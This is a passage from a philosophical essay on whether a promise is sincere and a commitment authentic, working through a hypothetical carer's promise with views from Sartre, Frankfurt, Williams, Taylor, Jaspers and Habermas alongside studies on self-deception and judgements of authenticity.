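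Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues nearly the opposite, that attitudes a speaker would not admit to having can determine both what she means and whether she is sincere. In his example, a speaker firmly believes that a friend should have a golden bathtub for her birthday, but would be ashamed to hold such a vulgar opinion. She says, "A golden bathtub would be nice," and thinks she is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that her hidden belief can make it an assertion. Anna may be making the reverse mistake. She takes herself to be promising, but perhaps she is only trying to comfort a frightened man. If her hidden attitude determines what she means, she has sincerely comforted him and is wrong about having promised. Ben would find this a poor excuse, since they both heard a promise. Another problem with this view is that Anna may not be able to tell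 whether she is being sincere even as she speaks.

Eriksson's proposal, which he calls sincerity as a communicative virtue, adds three requirements to Ridge's condition. The speaker must want her hearer to learn her state of mind from what she says, must not want him to infer anything about it that she thinks false, and must be properly justified in expressing it. The second requirement is aimed at people who mislead by telling the truth, as St Athanasius did when his persecutors met him on a river and asked where Athanasius was. He said "Not far away" and rowed on. To show why justification is needed, Eriksson describes a husband who has been unfaithful many times and has promised each time to stop. The husband believes each promise as he makes it, but by now he should know better, so Eriksson doubts that he is sincere. His promise would be easier to accept if he had just come back from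 treatment.

Anna's promise fails this test, because the evidence on her laptop should have stopped her from making it. This is probably Ben's complaint too, since he might more easily forgive a woman who could not have known her own mind than one who never looked. Some philosophers hold that people should examine their beliefs more carefully the more harm those beliefs could do to others. By that standard, Anna should have examined hers very carefully before Ben gave up a place in a care home because of them. Others doubt that people can be blamed for a bias they are unaware of. But Anna has some awareness, since she has doubts and chooses which friend to discuss them with.

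A drawback of Eriksson's proposal is that it makes sincerity depend partly on the quality of a speaker's evidence. Two people could have the same feelings and intentions and say the same thing, yet only one of them would be sincere. The couples who marry despite knowing the divorce rate might also count as insincere, unless they have reason to think they will do better than others.

| When a promise to stay is sincere | Anna wrongly thinks she intends to stay | Anna wrongly thinks she has decided to go | Price |
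|---|---|---|---|
| She intends to stay (Searle) | Insincere | Sincere | Honest people can be insincere, and would-be liars sincere |
| She believes that she has the intention she believes her words express (Ridge) | Sincere | Insincere | Her sincerity does not show that the intention exists |
| Her words match her conscious attitudes (Stokke) | Sincere | Insincere | Plans that she keeps out of her mind do not count |
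| She meets Ridge's condition, wants to inform and not mislead, and has good grounds (Eriksson) | Insincere | Insincere | Sincerity depends partly on her evidence |

In *The trouble with being sincere*, Kahane and Chan (2011) criticize both the simple view that a sincere speaker believes what she asserts and several replacements for it, including the view that she must believe that she believes it. Eriksson concludes that people use the word "sincere" for different purposes that no single definition suits. Ridge's definition has a practical advantage for verification because it separates lying from self-deception, and observers need different evidence to detect each. Someone who prefers Searle's definition can describe the same facts, but must ask of every insincere promise whether the speaker knew it was insincere.

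Whichever definition Ben adopts, he wanted more from Anna than information. *Problems of sincerity* (Moran, 2005) questions the idea that sincerity matters only because it gives hearers access to a speaker's beliefs. If that were the only reason, a machine that let Ben read Anna's mind would serve him at least as well as her honesty. He might learn about the flats from such a machine, but it could not make him a promise.

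### Sartre against the demand for sincerity

Suppose Ben's sister finds out what Anna has been doing and says, "Be honest. You're the kind of person who leaves." Sartre would think the sister is also deceiving herself, or at least inviting Anna to. In *Being and Nothingness* he describes a man who has slept with men all his life but has an explanation for every affair and refuses to call himself a homosexual. His friend, whom Sartre calls the champion of sincerity, demands that he admit what he is.

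Sartre thinks each of them ignores half of the truth. A person has a past and a situation that he did not choose or can no longer change, which Sartre calls his facticity. He is also free to go beyond them, and what he has done so far does not settle what he will do next. Bad faith is the attempt to escape this freedom, or the responsibility that comes with it, by acknowledging only facticity or only freedom. The man in the example appeals to his freedom to deny his record, while his friend asks him to be a homosexual in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell, as if his record left him no freedom.

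A confession that seems honest can serve the same purpose. Someone who says "I am a selfish person" may be relieved to think that his nature explains his selfishness, because then he doesn't have to decide whether to go on being selfish. If Anna answered the sister, "You're right, I've always been like that," she would no longer be lying to herself about the flats, but she would be pretending that she has no choice about moving into one. She made the same mistake in a more flattering form when she thought, "I'm not the kind of person who could leave."

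The argument works well against claims about what kind of person somebody is. It is much weaker against "I intend to stay", which reports a decision Anna could reverse rather than a fact about her nature. Sartre himself says that the gambler sincerely decided to quit. He also allows that people can be sincere about their past, since the past is fixed as a thing is. The sister could therefore meet his objection by saying, "You've looked at eleven flats and haven't sent me one." She would then be asking Anna to acknowledge what she has done, while leaving open what she does next.

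A description of someone's character also probably doesn't have to deny her freedom. "You tend to leave when things get hard" can be true of Anna without forcing her to go, and she may need to know it if she wants to behave differently this time. Sartre's account also depends on his view that consciousness is always aware of itself, which implies that a person in bad faith must in some way know what she is fleeing. If Anna has only a suspicion and a habit of misreading evidence, as in Mele's account, she may need someone to show her the evidence more than to tell her she is free.

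### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

*Existenz and Nothingness* (Sawyer, 2018), an essay on Sartre and Jaspers, quotes a *Seinfeld* character's advice to a friend facing a lie detector: "It's not a lie…if you believe it." The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel similarly think that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to keep the truth in mind, invent a story that fits, and suppress any sign of strain. Someone who believes her own story doesn't have to do any of this. She can also speak more confidently, and if others find out that what she said was false, they may punish her less because she did not know.

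The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections from critics. If people are as bad at detecting lies as experiments suggest, liars had little to gain by believing their own lies. Strangers in those experiments believed truth-tellers only eight percentage points more often than liars, so even a self-deceiver who was believed as often as a truth-teller would have gained only that much. The gain might be larger among people who know each other well and can punish liars. Some evidence suggests that people trust habitual self-deceivers less than they trust other people. Von Hippel and Trivers suppose that self-deceivers keep the truth somewhere in their minds, and Funkhouser points out that this could produce telltale signs of its own. Other critics think that self-deception is a by-product of how people form beliefs, and that natural selection never favoured it for its own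 sake.

In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested part of the theory by asking students to hold an arm in painfully cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that bearing the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. Holding out could not change anyone's heart, but the students tended to alter their times in the direction that suggested a healthy one, and most denied trying to. Quattrone and Tversky saw this as self-deception because the students seemed to produce the reassuring result themselves and then treat it as a discovery.

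Mele has criticised experiments that claim to show people holding both beliefs at once, and his account would apply here. A student who wanted a healthy heart may have found the water a little more bearable without believing that he was cheating. Even so, the experiment is uncomfortable for anyone who looks to her own conduct for reassurance. Anna may visit the hospital partly so that she can tell herself she is the kind of partner who visits, and then count the visit as evidence that she is.

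Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested persuasion more directly. They paid people to persuade others that a stranger was likeable or unlikeable, and let them decide how much to learn about him first. Participants tended to gather information in a way that favoured the view they had to argue, came to believe that view themselves, and persuaded others better as a result. Their belief may not have made the difference, though, because someone who has collected mostly facts that support their case also has better material for an argument.

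Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) addressed this problem by changing people's confidence separately. Participants took a demanding test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others in a short conversation that they had done well. Those who expected the conversation privately overrated their performance by more than the others did. The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback, and those whose confidence rose by chance were more persuasive afterwards. This is better evidence that believing a claim helps a person persuade others of it. But a person who is confident because of lucky feedback has not deceived herself, so the experiment separately supports the claims that people become overconfident when they expect to persuade others and that confidence makes them more persuasive. Neither finding shows why self-deception evolved.

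Unnsteinsson mentions evidence that people may mislead others without noticing. Professionals speak in a lower voice when they give expert advice than when they give directions in the street, apparently without realizing it. If people can lower their voices for effect without noticing, Anna may well have sounded steadier than she was.

None of these participants made a promise they would have to keep, but the experiments suggest that people become convinced most easily when they have somebody to convince. Anna had Ben in front of her, and he badly wanted to hear that she would stay.

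### When nobody is lying

A perfect lie detector could not distinguish this Anna from one who is truly resolved to stay, since neither is lying. Suppose Ben's sister starts with a probability of 0.7 that Anna is resolved to stay, 0.2 that she is deceiving herself and 0.1 that she is lying. The sister then learns that Anna has been looking at flats for one person, supposedly for her, and has never mentioned it. She thinks the chance of this is 2 per cent if Anna is resolved to stay, and 40 per cent if Anna is deceiving herself or lying (the numbers are again invented).

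| What the sister learns | Resolved | Self-deceived | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Anna passes a perfect lie detector | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Anna has looked at flats and not told her | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |

Anna's passing the lie detector test makes the sister only slightly more confident that Anna is resolved, while learning about the flats makes her much less confident. Once the sister knows about the flats, Anna's honesty mostly shows that Anna is deceiving herself rather than lying. So when someone believes her own story, observers learn most by comparing what she says with what she does.

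Anna could make the same comparison more easily than anyone else, because she has seen every advertisement, but she has a motive not to. According to Sawyer, Sartre distinguished ignorance that no one can avoid from ignorance that people choose, and held that a person who says she does not know something is aware that she could find out. Nobody knows how Ben's illness will develop, but Anna could find out this evening how many flats she has looked at. If she puts it off, she is partly responsible for not knowing. The philosopher Richard Holton would call someone who openly admitted that she was avoiding the question wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived. Ben would be better off with such a person than with someone self-deceived, since she would at least warn him that she had not looked.

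A mismatch between words and conduct can have innocent causes. If Anna had sent the advertisements to the sister, they would have shown only that she was being helpful. If she has worked out how she would live on her own salary, she may be afraid that Ben will die. She may also be fully resolved and sometimes fall short, as Peter did in the courtyard. The sister should therefore give more weight to conduct that Anna hides or explains badly than to conduct that merely looks disloyal. It also helps to ask for the explanation before mentioning the evidence against it. If Anna says that she has been sending the advertisements on, the sister knows that this is false, and Anna may have to notice it for the first time.

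*Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a reply to Mele, argues that nobody can establish in practice that a person meets his conditions. An observer would have to know what evidence Anna had, how strongly it pointed towards leaving, and whether a wish had distorted the way she read it. People who accuse others of self-deception are therefore inferring a great deal, and often judging them morally as well. Observers' own wishes may also affect their judgment. Ben wants Anna to stay, so he will be inclined to accept that the flats were for his sister. His sister would have to look after him if Anna left, so she may prefer not to ask why nobody sent her the advertisements.

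## Whether a commitment is the agent's own

Suppose Ben's sister was wrong about the flats. Anna intends to stay, knows that she does, and is hiding nothing. But she made up her mind during her mother's phone call on the day of the diagnosis, without ever considering whether to stay. Her resolve is authentic only if it is her own, and philosophers disagree about what makes a commitment a person's own.

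Two more examples help show where they disagree. Ruth grew up in a devout family, and at seventeen, at a church camp, she had the conversion her parents had always prayed for. Tom joined a religious community at twenty. Its members share a house, work long days, discourage calls home and confess their doubts to one another every evening. After a year he says he would give up anything for the community. Ruth and Tom are as sincere as Anna. Most people would probably accept that Ruth's faith is her own, suspect that Tom's isn't, and hesitate over Anna. Yet in all three cases, the people around them wanted the result that came about.

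### A self already there

In *Truth and truthfulness*, Williams (2002) traces modern ideas of authenticity to two eighteenth-century writers, Rousseau and Diderot. Rousseau thought that each person has a real self, which they can find by looking inward and reveal by speaking frankly. He admitted in his *Confessions* that he had probably got facts and dates wrong, but said he could not be deceived about what he had felt. He expected to find a steady, good character beneath his changing moods.

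On this view, a commitment is Anna's own if it comes from the self she finds when she looks inward. She is much better placed than anyone else to have evidence of this, and other people can only rely on what she tells them.

Rousseau's own case shows how unreliable that word can be. As a young man he stole a ribbon and blamed a fellow servant, who lost her job. He felt remorse all his life, but he also said he had named her because he was fond of her and had meant to give her the ribbon. Williams calls this a "touching achievement of self-deception". Rousseau treated the harm he did as a moment of weakness that did not express his real self, an excuse anybody could use for anything. He believed he had hidden nothing, so when people failed to see his good intentions, he concluded that they must be malicious. In his last book he admitted that knowing himself was harder than he had supposed.

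It is also hard to distinguish Ruth from Tom on this view. Ruth says that at the camp she found something that had been in her all along. Tom says the same about his first month in the community. Ruth's faith does go back further, but only because her parents started earlier than Tom's leaders did. Tom's leaders could even defend themselves with Rousseau's political theory, in which good laws bring out citizens' real selves and so can "force one to be free".

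Rousseau is less confident in his novel *La nouvelle Héloïse* than in his theory. Its heroine, Julie, gives up her lover and marries a virtuous man she does not love. At the wedding she feels that God has given her back to herself, and sincerely says so. But her last letters can be read as showing that the real Julie was the one who never stopped loving her former lover. Anna may have felt restored to herself in the same way when she put down the telephone. Sartre would add that it is bad faith to look for a fixed character that determines what one will do.

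### A self that other people steady

Rameau's nephew, the flatterer in Diderot's dialogue, has no steady character. He says whatever is in his mind, and an hour later something else is in it. Williams thinks the nephew is more spontaneous than Hegel allowed, and less reflective than the respectable man he talks to. The nephew is sincere, even about his flattery, and hardly deceives himself. Still, Williams doubts that opinions are beliefs if they change too often for no outside reason, and he calls such opinions "propositional moods".

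Williams takes from Diderot the idea that everyone's mind is somewhat like this, and that dealing with other people steadies it. A thought often comes with a feeling before it is either a belief or a desire. Somebody then asks what we think or want, because they need to rely on the answer. Once we have answered, we are inclined to stand by what we said, partly because we want to be able to rely on them too. In time we may come to believe or want it.

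On the night of the diagnosis, Anna may have pictured herself at Ben's bedside, felt very afraid, and wished the whole thing would go away. Ben looked at her and she said she would stay. He told his sister, who thanked her, and Anna began to plan the winter as someone who was staying. If Williams is right, her promise may have helped create the resolve it seemed to report. This complicates the question of whether she meant it, since there may have been nothing definite in her mind that night for her words to match.

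Diderot wrote that our real opinion is the one to which we have most regularly returned. On this view, Anna's real resolve is likewise the one she keeps coming back to. Ben's sister may be a better judge of that than Anna, because she has heard Anna talk about the future on thirty different days, while Anna, on a bad day, may mostly notice how she feels at the time.

But Tom's community steadies people well, so steadiness can't be enough to make a commitment the agent's own. According to Williams, other people can help someone think about what to do because their wishes differ from hers, and they can stop her from mistaking a wish for a fact. But they can also share her fantasy and strengthen it. Everyone in Tom's house wants him to believe the same thing. Anna's mother also wanted a particular answer from her, but Anna has friends who don't care what her mother thinks.

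Williams adds that a person comes to *acknowledge* a commitment or identity, which is more than noticing a fact about himself and less free than making a choice. Many assimilated Jews in the 1930s, for example, had always known they were Jewish but came to feel that they could not, without evasion, go on living as though it made no difference. In Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain*, by contrast, Coleman Silk arrives at a black university, finds he is expected to be part of a "we", and refuses. Williams says that the identity is not Silk's if he can live honestly with the refusal.

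The test is therefore whether someone can live with a commitment without fantasy, and some of the evidence will come only later. If the community's house burns down and Tom goes home, his leaving is not evidence about whether the life was authentically his. It would count against the commitment if he could keep it up only by never thinking about certain things. Williams also asks how coercive the pressure was, whether the institution acts in good faith, and whether its members are what the newcomer takes them to be. An outsider can investigate all of these. For example, Tom's brother could find out where the money goes, a question Tom may have learned not to ask.

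### Endorsement, and how to manufacture it

Harry Frankfurt explains what makes a desire a person's own without appealing to a hidden self. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he compares two addicts who both want the drug. One hates this desire, while the other is content to have it. The reluctant addict identifies with his wish to abstain, so in an important sense the craving that defeats him is not his own. On this account, a commitment belongs to a person if she wants it to be what moves her.

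Gary Watson objected that wanting to have a desire is only another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. If its authority depends on a third desire, the series never ends. Frankfurt later compared ending the series to checking a sum. A person could always check again, but stops when he is confident that another check would give the same result. On his account, someone is wholehearted about a desire if he understands what moves him and has no wish to change it. He could question the desire again but has no reason to.

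On the day of the call, Anna's resolve did not meet this standard. She had no reservations about it, but only because she had not examined it. If she now understands how she came to it and is content to act on it, it has become her own. She is in a good position to say whether she is content, though others may notice signs that she would rather overlook, such as her relief when the hospital cancels a visit.

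Tom passes Frankfurt's test more easily than Anna does. He has examined himself every evening for a year, and above all he wants to keep the desires he has. But he learned from the evening confessions to be ashamed of his doubts and to wish them gone, so the confessions shaped the attitudes that now lead him to approve of his commitment.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that if a person really identifies with what moves him, it does not matter how he came to do so, because circumstances we did not choose have shaped all of us. Ruth's case is the best argument for his view. Her parents began to shape her before she could object, and if that meant her faith was not her own, hardly anyone would have a commitment of their own.

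Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a strong counterexample to the view that endorsing a value is enough to make it one's own. Ann is a philosopher who works all the time and values doing so. Beth, her colleague, has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers who, without Beth's knowledge, replace her values with Ann's overnight. Both women now endorse their working lives equally, but it is hard to believe that Beth's new values are as much her own as Ann's are, because the brainwashers removed the values by which Beth could have judged the new ones.

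John Christman proposed a test that takes this history into account. An attitude is the person's own only if she would not have resisted had she attended to how it was being formed, and the process must not have disabled her judgement. Suppose Tom's brother shows him the community's guide for recruiters, which advises keeping newcomers tired and praising them whenever they criticise their families. If Tom is appalled, his commitment probably wasn't his own. If he doesn't mind, his brother still has to find out whether the community taught him not to mind. Outsiders may have better evidence of this than Tom does, because his old friends remember what he valued before he joined.

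This gives a reason to treat Ruth differently. Nobody hid Sunday school from her, and it did not override earlier values, because she had none. But the reason is uncomfortable, because it favours any group that reaches people young enough. A better reason might be that Ruth's parents also sent her to an ordinary school and let her read what she liked, which gave her the means to disagree with them.

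### A self formed in conversation

Charles Taylor thinks it is a mistake to search for a self untouched by other people. In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), he argues that we can understand ourselves only in languages we learn from others, among which he counts gestures, art and love as well as words. We work out who we are in conversation with the people who matter to us, sometimes by fighting against what they want us to be, and the conversation continues in our heads after they die. Anna's mother would therefore have a part in any resolve Anna formed, including a resolve to leave.

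Taylor also separates how a person takes up a commitment from what it is about. Anna has to take up her commitment herself, but it need not be *about* herself. Ruth's faith can be her own although its object is God and its prayers are centuries old. Taylor adds that choosing something does not make it worth choosing, and that people can define themselves only by things whose importance they did not invent. He remarks that having exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head might make a person unique, but it would not matter.

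On this account, the evidence is whether Anna has answered her mother. She might have reasons for staying that her mother never gave, or be able to say what is wrong with the family's rule even if she keeps it. The people who talk with her can judge this well, and better than someone who only watches. The worrying sign with Tom is that his community has a name for every objection. If he calls each doubt "pride" before he has finished thinking it, he has lost some of the language he would need to disagree.

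But this evidence favours people who talk well, as asylum interviews do. Lionel Trilling, who traced how authenticity replaced sincerity as an ideal, found authenticity in the shepherd of Wordsworth's poem *Michael*, who grieves for his lost son and explains nothing. It would be absurd to say that the grief isn't his just because he can't discuss it. Taylor might reply that the shepherd's work and silence are also expressions, but a visitor would need to know him very well to read them. Taylor's account also does not specify how open a conversation must be before a commitment formed in it counts as one's own, and Tom's case depends on the answer.

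### Other people's verdicts

Most people readily say what somebody is "really" like deep down, and Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how they decide. Observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad, so their judgements varied with their own values. Asked about a man who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, for example, liberals tend to see his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief.

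In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated two of the three experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for better or worse, and judged how far the new behaviour reflected the true self. They again attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, but the difference was smaller. When people had to choose between the true self and a "surface" self, the effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original. Politics influenced the judgements much more than before, at 0.35 instead of 0.04, although Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people call themselves something other than liberal or conservative.

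These results suggest that an observer who calls a commitment "really her" may mostly be expressing approval of it. Ruth's pastor will think her faith reflects her true self, while an atheist uncle will think her doubts do. Most people admire those who stay with a sick partner, so they will tend to think Anna's resolve to stay is truly her own. An observer can check for this bias by imagining that the same process had led to a different decision. If Anna's mother had called to say how lucky the firm abroad was to get her, and Anna had hung up resolved to go, many people would say her mother had talked her into it.

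Whether other people can see someone's authenticity is a separate question. In *Are You for Real?*, Bailey and Levy (2022) studied 778 business students whose course had randomly assigned them to small teams. The students rated themselves on statements such as "I would describe myself as an authentic person", and some weeks later their team-mates rated them on the same statements. Across 4,040 pairs of ratings, self-ratings and team-mates' ratings were practically unrelated, although the same team-mates agreed reasonably well with people's own ratings of how extraverted they were. Team-mates rated people as more authentic than those people rated themselves, and students who thought themselves authentic gave higher ratings to everyone. In the first of the two year groups, students who knew a team-mate better gave more flattering ratings, which widened the gap between their ratings and that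 person's own.

The comparison assumes the students were right about themselves. Scientific American's *Authenticity under Fire* points out that almost every measure of authenticity relies on self-reports, though people often don't know what they are like. It also asks whether you are truer to yourself when you tell a waiter what you think of him or when you hold back because you value kindness. If the team-mates were right and the students wrong, the team-mates should have agreed with one another, but they hardly did. Differences between the people being rated explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

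Castro (2022), in *Can We Discern Authenticity in Others?*, got more positive results on the narrower question of how authentic someone felt on a particular occasion. Romantic partners judged this accurately in daily life and in laboratory conversations, and so did strangers who watched videos. It is presumably easier to see that someone is at ease this evening than to see whether she is generally true to herself. However, couples' judgements were no longer accurate after they had discussed a conflict, which is when Ben would most want to know.

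Other results suggest that observers judge authenticity largely by how much they like the person. In *Liking Predicts Judgments of Authenticity in Real-Time Interactions*, Rivera, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 622 people in small groups and found that liking someone predicted how authentic that person seemed more reliably than personality or mood did. In *Effects of regulating emotional expression on authenticity*, people who suppressed their emotions while discussing a painful event felt less authentic than others did. Their partners rated them as just as authentic, but liked them less.

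All these experiments measure how authentic people feel or seem, which is different from whether their commitments are their own. Bailey and Levy cite earlier research finding that feeling authentic depends more on being in a good mood than on acting in character. So Tom, in his first happy months, might have reported feeling more authentic than Ruth or Anna.

### What an observer can establish

Without seeing the true self, an observer can still investigate the history of a commitment and the pressure that remains on the person. Letters, dates and old friends can show what Tom wanted before he joined, what the community told him, and what it kept from him. To learn about the pressure, Tom's brother can ask what happened to the last person who left, and Ben's sister can ask whether Anna's mother would still speak to Anna if Anna left. People under pressure may underestimate it because they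 seldom test it.

The observer can also find out whether the commitment survives reflection. Suppose Tom spends six months working in another city, where he sees his old friends and reads what former members have written, and he still wants to go back. His brother had thought it equally likely that Tom's resolve did or did not depend on the community. Using invented numbers, if eight in ten people whose resolve no longer needed the community would still want to return, but only two in ten of those whose resolve depended on it, the brother should now be 80 per cent sure that Tom's resolve can stand without it. The six months must be free of pressure from the community's opponents as well as from the community. If Tom's family locked him in a hotel room until he recanted, they would learn only that pressure can make him recant.

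Tom's return would not settle whether the commitment is his. Frankfurt would say it is if Tom is wholehearted. Mele's example gives a reason to doubt this, because Beth would also want her new life after six months if the brainwashing had worked well. Taylor would want to know what Tom said to the former members, while Rousseau would still look to Tom for the answer. Even if Tom's brother knew every fact about those months, he would still have to decide which of these philosophers is right about the self.

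To know whether Anna will stay if her mother dies or changes her mind, Ben needs to know only what her resolve depends on now. He needs a theory of the self only if he also wants her to stay because of her own commitment rather than her family's custom. Even then, the telephone call matters less than it seemed to, because on Frankfurt's and Taylor's accounts, a resolve that Anna took over from her mother in the autumn can have become her own by spring.

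## Whether a commitment must be tested again in communication

Anna's resolve can become her own between autumn and spring, but it can also weaken in that time. By March, Ben needs help on the stairs, Anna has slept badly for months, and neither of them has mentioned the promise since the night she made it. Ben could assume that nothing has changed, ask her, or arrange a small trial and watch what she does. Jaspers thought that people have to become certain of such a commitment again and again, and that they need each other's questions to do it. But there is also a long tradition of warning people like Ben that a test can destroy what they hope to find.

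### Loving struggle

*Karl Jaspers' Conceptions of the Meaning of Life* describes four kinds of communication that Jaspers distinguished. In the most basic kind, people use one another to get what they need. In the second, they reason together about a problem, as engineers do, and any competent person could take another's place. In the third, they share an idea of a whole they belong to, such as a family or a university. The fourth, existential communication, takes place between two people who are irreplaceable to each other, such as friends or spouses.

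Jaspers also calls this fourth kind "loving struggle", a fight in which each person hands the other all their weapons. Suppose Ben points out to Anna that she leaves the room whenever his sister talks about next year. Anna admits that she resents having given up the post abroad, and that on some nights she has wished he would go into the care home. Ben admits that he has exaggerated his bad days to keep her near him. Each could use the other's admissions against them in a later quarrel.

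They also risk more than a quarrel, because Anna may discover that she wants to leave, and Ben may discover that he has been holding her by making her feel guilty. Shady (2018), in *The Religion of Co-Existence*, quotes Jaspers's view that a person has to keep risking loneliness to become himself with someone else, or else lose himself in the other person. Anna can't bring the conversation about alone, because Ben has to do his part.

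Trying to win would make no sense for either of them. If Ben argued Anna into saying she was happy to stay, he would only hear his own wish repeated. He wants to know what she thinks, and she can tell him only if she is free to disappoint him. Jaspers says that I cannot be free unless the other is, and Shady adds that neither partner may impose a final truth or give up talking.

In a debate, by contrast, a speaker can hide the weak points of her case and win without believing any of it. An interrogator asks questions but does not have to answer them, and can usually punish the wrong answer. The draft board that questioned Philip Witmer told him nothing about its own doubts and could send him to war. *Transcendence and Existential Solidarity as Antidotes to Political Rupture* (Kroll, 2023) describes a further contrast with what Jaspers calls political dealing, which includes dealings within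 a family, where people pretend to have good will and to be ready to yield while each remains determined to get his way.

Couples can deal with each other in this way and call it openness. Jaspers lists some ways people deceive themselves about it. They want others to spare them, yet claim to see through themselves completely. They blame their nerves, yet expect others to treat them as free. They say they are ready to talk about anything while they keep quiet and defend themselves. Ben would be doing something like this if he told Anna she could say whatever she liked, then had a bad night whenever she did.

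### Why certainty does not last

Jaspers does not argue for renewal in one place, but his radio talks contain the steps of an argument for it. When someone has reached an unconditional resolve, he says, the questioning stops. But the person goes on living, the questions come back, and in a changed situation she has to win her certainty again. In the autumn, Anna was certain that she would stay with a man who was tired and frightened. By March, he is shouting at her. She may be just as resolved, but she reached her earlier certainty without considering his shouting.

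She cannot simply rely on her love, either. Jaspers thinks that people slip and confuse one motive with another, so they have to keep examining even their love. They go wrong just when they feel sure of themselves, and their motives become impure just when they think them pure. This may be why he warns that a person can betray even a long-held resolve in a moment.

Jaspers's remark about feeling sure probably means that people who feel sure stop checking, so an error they have already made can last for years. This is plausible, and it fits the experiments on self-deception, in which people mostly collected facts that supported what they wanted to say. Taken literally, the remark is too strong. It would mean that Anna was more likely to feel sure when she was wrong than when she was right, so Ben should become less confident each time she said she was certain. It would also count against Socrates,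 whom Jaspers admires and who seems to have been quite sure.

Part of the remedy is for Anna to examine herself. In *The Philosophical Life*, Jaspers (1951) recommends going over the day alone and asking where one has been insincere, evaded a responsibility or been dishonest with oneself. He adds in the German text that a person should judge her particular acts, because she has no access to the whole of herself. So Anna can ask why she let the telephone ring when Ben called from the bathroom, but not whether she is fundamentally a loyal person. Jaspers also suggests choosing words, such as "wait" or "think of the other person", to say to oneself in anger or despair.

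But he holds that if a person had only what she gains by reflecting alone, she would in effect have gained nothing. He writes that "truth begins with two". People are never finally satisfied with themselves and need others to judge what they do. He notes that even the dying heroes of the *Edda*, who seem to need nobody, console themselves with the thought that their fame will last. A person cares less about what the crowd thinks than about the opinion of the people who are important to her. Their judgement is the only one accessible in the world, though the final judgement would be God's.

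This gives Ben a limited role. He can tell Anna that she has become curt with him, and she should take that seriously because he is in a better position to notice it than she is. But he may be wrong, and she does not have to treat his judgement as binding. Jaspers says that someone who lives philosophically seeks criticism to see herself more clearly, not to submit to the critic. A reader who does not believe in God can keep most of this by taking "the final judgement belongs to God" to mean only that no human being's opinion settles the matter.

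Jaspers grants that a sceptic can deny that existential communication ever happens. He says people can believe in it but not know that they have it, and that they have lost it once they think they possess it. According to Kroll, he also held that no objective criterion shows whether it has succeeded, and that only the two people involved perceive its success. This is a problem if Ben wants to use such a conversation to find out about Anna, because two people who flatter each other may also feel that they have never been so honest.

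Tom's religious community shows how serious the difficulty is, because its members would probably describe their evening confessions as a loving struggle for one another's souls. Even without a criterion of success, Jaspers's description suggests questions Tom's brother could ask, such as whether the leaders confess too and whether anyone has ever changed a leader's mind. If only the newcomers have to make themselves vulnerable, the confession is an interrogation. These questions can rule out some false cases, though a conversation between equals could still go wrong.

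*Karl Jaspers' Conceptions of the Meaning of Life* raises a more general objection. Jaspers sometimes presents his philosophical sentences as mere signposts to something nobody can state, and expects readers to set aside their literal meaning. The article does not read him this way, because there would then be nothing left to interpret or discuss. Anyone who wants to know whether he is right about renewal also has to consider what his sentences literally say.

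### What conversation cannot settle

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of a later generation, also made communication central to his work, but he thought talking could not settle whether a speaker was sincere. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argues that anyone who seriously says something to another person makes three claims, any of which the hearer can challenge. The speaker claims that what she says or presupposes is true, that she is right to say it in the circumstances, and that she is truthful about what she thinks, feels or intends.

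Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a seminar student to bring him a glass of water. The student can object that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back in time, which challenges a factual presupposition of the request. He can object that the professor has no right to treat him as an employee, which challenges the rightness of the request. Or he can object that the professor only wants to belittle him in front of the others, which challenges the professor's truthfulness.

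Ben can challenge Anna in the same three ways. If he says she won't be strong enough to lift him in five years, she can answer with facts about hoists and nurses. If he says she has no right to promise this when they have a daughter to think of, she can give reasons why the promise is compatible with her duties. In both cases, somebody else could make the argument for her. But if he says, "You don't mean it", she has no comparable answer, because any reason she gives for believing her raises the question of whether she is truthful about that too.

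Habermas therefore holds that a speaker can show her sincerity only through what she does, not by giving grounds for it. Her insincerity shows when her words do not fit her related past or future conduct. A patient who deceives himself may come to see through the illusion with the help of an analyst's interpretations, and Habermas counts his willingness to do so as a kind of rationality. But he does not treat this as ordinary argument, because the analyst and the patient do not start out as equals.

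Conduct is a good test of a promise's sincerity only for a while after the promise is made. If Anna had rung a letting agent the morning after her promise, Ben would have had strong evidence that she was untruthful. If she leaves him after six years, she may well have meant what she said and changed since. As time passes, Ben can learn more from her conduct about her present resolve and less about the resolve she expressed that night. Habermas's test can thus show fairly soon that Anna was insincere, but passing it now cannot establish that she will still be committed when she is fifty.

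How Anna takes part in a conversation is also conduct, so Jaspers and Habermas may disagree less than they seem to about whether Ben should talk to her or watch her. Ben can notice whether she mentions her resentment before he asks about it, whether she stays in the room when he brings up next year, and whether she does on Tuesday what she said on Sunday she would do. If she were only waiting for a good moment to leave, she could easily say that she is committed to him, but she would find it harder to keep up months of conversation in which she admits things to her own disadvantage.

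### The husband who wanted to be certain

Ben may find all this too slow. In a tale in the first part of Cervantes's *Don Quixote* (1605), a Florentine named Anselmo thinks his wife, Camila, is perfect, but decides that he cannot know how good she is until someone has tempted her. He asks his best friend, Lotario, to try to seduce her. Lotario tells him to imagine owning a diamond that every expert has pronounced flawless. It would be foolish to hit it with a hammer, because it would be worth no more if it survived and he would lose everything if it broke.

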